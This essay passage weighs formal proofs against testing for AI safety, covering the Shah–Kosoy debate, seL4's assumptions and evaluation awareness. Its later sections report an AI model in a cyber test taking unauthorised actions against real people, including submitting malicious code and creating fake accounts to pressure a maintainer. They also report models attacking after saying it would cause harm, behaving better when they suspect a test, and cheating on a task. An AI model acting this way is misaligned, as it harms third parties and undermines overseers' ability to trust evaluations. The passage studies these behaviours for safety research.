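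MIRI gives further examples of attacks that formal requirements did not cover. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying its error messages, and other attackers have used a computer's power consumption or radiation. Proofs can also be wrong. A 2007 digital signature scheme called OMS had an undetected error in a four-page proof, and researchers showed two years later that the scheme was easy to break. A proof assistant could have caught the error in OMS, but not the omission of error messages from the formal requirements.

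MIRI expects a formal definition of "friendliness" to be much harder to get right than one of security, because it involves a lot of philosophy. Yet MIRI also states that an AI without a proof "definitely won't work". The cryptographic examples don't support this claim, since cases in which a proof was not enough are no evidence that one is necessary.

### Shah's charge and Kosoy's replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated the value of theory with Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism. Shah objects to theoretical guarantees of safety, not to theory in general. A mathematical definition would change Shah's mind if it captured safety without "passing the buck" by moving the hard part into an assumption. Such a definition could become a program that labels any AI "safe" or "unsafe". Shah would accept the program even if it needed unlimited computing power and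 sometimes rejected safe AIs.

The alignment theorems so far mostly support Shah's view. The debate theorems define the right answer as whatever human judgements imply, and Nayebi's proof of corrigibility requires designers to specify five utilities correctly. Still, reducing a hard problem to an assumption is progress if the assumption is easier to establish. It is easier to determine whether a person can judge one step of an argument than whether a thousand-page argument is honest. Replacing "the AI is safe" with "the AI has the right utilities" achieves much less.

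Shah's main example is a bridge whose designer assumes that the forces on it will never exceed some value K and proves that it cannot collapse. It collapses anyway because of resonance. Kosoy replied that a proof covering all forces below K would already cover resonance, which follows from the equations of motion. A lightly damped structure may swing 50 times as far under a rhythmic push at its natural frequency as under a steady push of the same strength, and a designer who had never heard of resonance could still derive this from the equations. Kosoy sees this as a reason to value theory, since people do not have to list every way a thing can fail.

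Shah answered that the bridge was unsafe, so no proof from realistic assumptions could have shown otherwise. The designer could only fail to find a proof or assume something false, and Shah expects the same in any complicated setting. Both points seem right. Failing to find a proof is a useful warning, but a designer under pressure may respond by considering only steady loads, which makes a proof possible but hides the danger.

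Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about what mathematics can express. An informal argument can start from a claim such as "a human thinking for a day is safe". Shah thought that a proof about a neural network has no terms for such a claim. Kosoy would treat the day's thinking as a mathematical function, and assume that the function's output is safe in some defined sense and that the function belongs to a class the network can learn. A theorem could then show that an AI trained to imitate the person is safe. Shah expected to find at least one of these assumptions implausible.

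Kosoy argues for theory largely on the grounds that people need it to extrapolate. Engineers can test a Mars spacecraft's parts on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars. Shah replied that people routinely extrapolate without theorems, for instance when they write code or make a sandwich from slightly different ingredients. But a sandwich like that is close to ones people have made before, and a bad one does little harm. An AI far more capable than any that people have tested would differ much more from its predecessors and could do serious harm.

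Kosoy and Shah are closer on timing. Kosoy accepts that when time is short, a mixture of unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning may be the best available. Shah compares two machines for reporting whether 21 coin tosses gave more heads than tails. One has a 1% chance of misreading each toss, and the other is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. The first gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Someone who relies on the second and guesses if it isn't ready is right 75% of the time. Shah was defending a less ambitious kind of alignment, but the same calculation applies to a proof that may not be finished in time.

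### The fine print

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to read only after a disaster. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned the seL4 kernel alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explained why its proofs do not support such claims. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

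In November 2012 a team finished proving that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between partitions, after three and a half person-years of work. They warned in their paper that the proof could miss parts of a processor that the kernel never reads, for example after a move to a new kind of chip. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a gap on a chip for which the team had already verified the kernel. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so two programs it was supposed to isolate could have signalled to each other. Researchers then used a formal model of the processor to look for similar gaps. The proof rested on a false assumption, but unlike a claim that "experts consider the kernel secure", it came with a written warning that described this kind of failure.

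Murray and van Oorschot also conclude that nobody knows how to measure how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions fails. The seL4 theorem assumes that users have turned off device interrupts, the signals that hardware devices send to get the processor to respond. Nobody had proved a similar theorem for users who need interrupts and want only to keep programs out of each other's memory, though such users might reasonably expect one to hold. A theorem with a false assumption formally implies nothing about the system in use, whereas a test on a slightly different system usually still provides weak evidence.

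Proofs can also affect what people build. WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, establishes a key in a single round of messages. To analyse it with standard techniques, Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added another message and proved the modified protocol secure. Adopting their version would mean giving up the single round. Murray and van Oorschot point out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or just makes the proof possible.

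### Formalising what is easy to formalise

A critique on the forum LessWrong raises a similar worry about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The writer compares parts of the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose equations about the unconscious looked precise but made no testable predictions. One example is an attempt to define an agent's "boundary" as an approximate *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates what happens inside the agent from what happens outside. The writer finds the informal idea useful but doubts that the formula makes it clearer.

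Readers objected that the critique faults the field both for too little rigour and for too much formalism. Another reply was that nobody can experiment on a superintelligent AI before one exists, so people need theory to see that far ahead. This justifies doing theory, but it does not show that the existing theories are about the right kind of agent. A reader who had surveyed the field for a talk made the more practical complaint that most of its research programmes began with the idealised agents of about 2014, and that few researchers have checked whether today's language models behave as the theories describe. For example, Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that chose between two levers.

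Theorems about training face the same difficulty. In one hypothetical case, a team uses differential equations to prove that training will produce a corrigible AI. The equations describe smooth change, but real training moves in small jumps, and at a critical point one jump puts the AI on a different path from the one the equations predict. A defender of theorems replied that researchers should begin with weak preconditions, test them, and only then build further results on them. The team had never compared its equations with a real training run, which would have revealed the error.

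### What testing assumes

Informal methods have assumptions too, though people seldom write them down. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of fuzzing, the method that Gopinathan's agent used on lean-zip. Fuzzing rules out memory errors in use only if testing reached every state that the program will reach in use, and they think this is almost never true of a sizeable program. Tests of AI also assume that the AI will behave in use as it did in the test, which may be false if the AI can recognise tests.

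An incident in July 2026 led researchers to examine this assumption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

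The model had described its targets as simulated. To see whether better information would have stopped the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed it in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, the model usually said that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds if the summary contained more than about four pieces of evidence. But in separate runs, where it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it attacked every time, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

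A tester who only questioned the model would therefore have been badly wrong about what it would do. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, in separate runs, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues think its better behaviour "may be partially explained" by its saying more often that the situation might be a test of its alignment. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, they again found that newer Claude models mentioned this possibility more often. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be trustworthy.

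Opus 5.5's clean record is hard to interpret because the model may be better aligned, better at spotting tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it does not help evaluators interpret good behaviour.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

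*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and nobody can correct the audit's results for it without one.

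A proof that covers every input would hold whether or not the AI recognised that it was being tested. Nobody can produce such a proof for a model of this size, so developers often have to choose between a strong guarantee about a simple component and weaker evidence about the whole AI.

### Comparing 27% with 0.1%

Suppose that a proof needs three independent assumptions and that each one holds in 90% of cases. All three hold in

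0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of cases, which leaves about 27% that the proof does not cover. If the failures always coincided, the figure would be 10%, and if they never overlapped it would be 30%.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%.

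The 27% and the 0.1% measure different things, so they don't show that testing is 270 times better. The 27% is the share of cases in which the proof guarantees nothing, though the system may work perfectly well in all of them. The 0.1% is an upper limit on the rate of actual failures, but only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. If 5% of real situations are unlike anything in the tests, the overall limit rises to about 5.1%. If an AI recognises 90% of the tests as tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit on its failure rate when it doesn't detect a test is about 1% at best.

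The 90% is also ambiguous. It may mean that an assumption holds on nine days out of ten, as an assumption about the speed of trains at a crossing might. Or it may mean that an expert is 90% sure of something that is either always true or always false, such as whether a mathematical problem is hard enough to protect a code. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who sells a million copies of the system, because in the second case the 27% is the chance that the proof covers none of them on any day.

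### Using proofs and tests together

Because proofs and tests have different weaknesses, a team can aim the tests at what the proof leaves open. With the same three assumptions, and taking the 90% to be a share of cases, the possibilities look like this:

| What the team does | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Proof alone | 27% |
| 3,000 clean tests of ordinary use | 0.1% |
| Proof, plus 3,000 clean checks of each assumption | 0.4% |
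| Proof, plus 3,000 clean tests of cases where an assumption fails | 0.03% |

The limits that involve tests are at 95% confidence. The last row multiplies 27% by 0.1% because the system can fail only in the uncovered cases, and the tests show that it rarely fails there. To get this limit, the team must be able to tell when an assumption fails and sample those cases fairly, which it can't do for an assumption nobody has noticed.

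Checking the assumptions gives a weaker limit than testing ordinary use, but it is often the only safe option. Engineers can time 3,000 closings of a crossing gate when no train is nearby, but they can't safely test the crossing by driving cars in front of trains. It would also be unsafe to test a DNA synthesiser's lock by releasing what the machine makes.

Mathematics can also show how far an assumption may slip. Kosoy suggests analysing how violations of the assumptions affect the result, then using outside knowledge to check that they stay within the permitted margin. The proof about the railway crossing set separate limits on the trains' speed and the gate's closing time. A better version needs only

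speed × closing time < 200 metres

A gate that closes in 8 seconds is then safe for trains just below 25 metres per second, although the original proof covered speeds only up to 20. This partly answers Murray and van Oorschot's question about what remains when an assumption fails, at least where someone can write down such a formula. Engineers in other fields apply a similar idea by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. One participant in the debate over proofs observes that AI developers cannot do this because they don't know which quantity to double.

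Combining the methods also reduces the problem of AIs that recognise tests. A gate or a temperature sensor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so 3,000 clean checks of a sensor are better evidence than 3,000 clean runs of an AI that suspects it is being tested. This helps most when a small proven component, such as a gatekeeper, limits what the AI can do and the remaining assumptions concern hardware. It helps much less with theorems such as those about debate, which assume that training has taught the AI to play its best, because an AI under test may be able to hide that the training failed.
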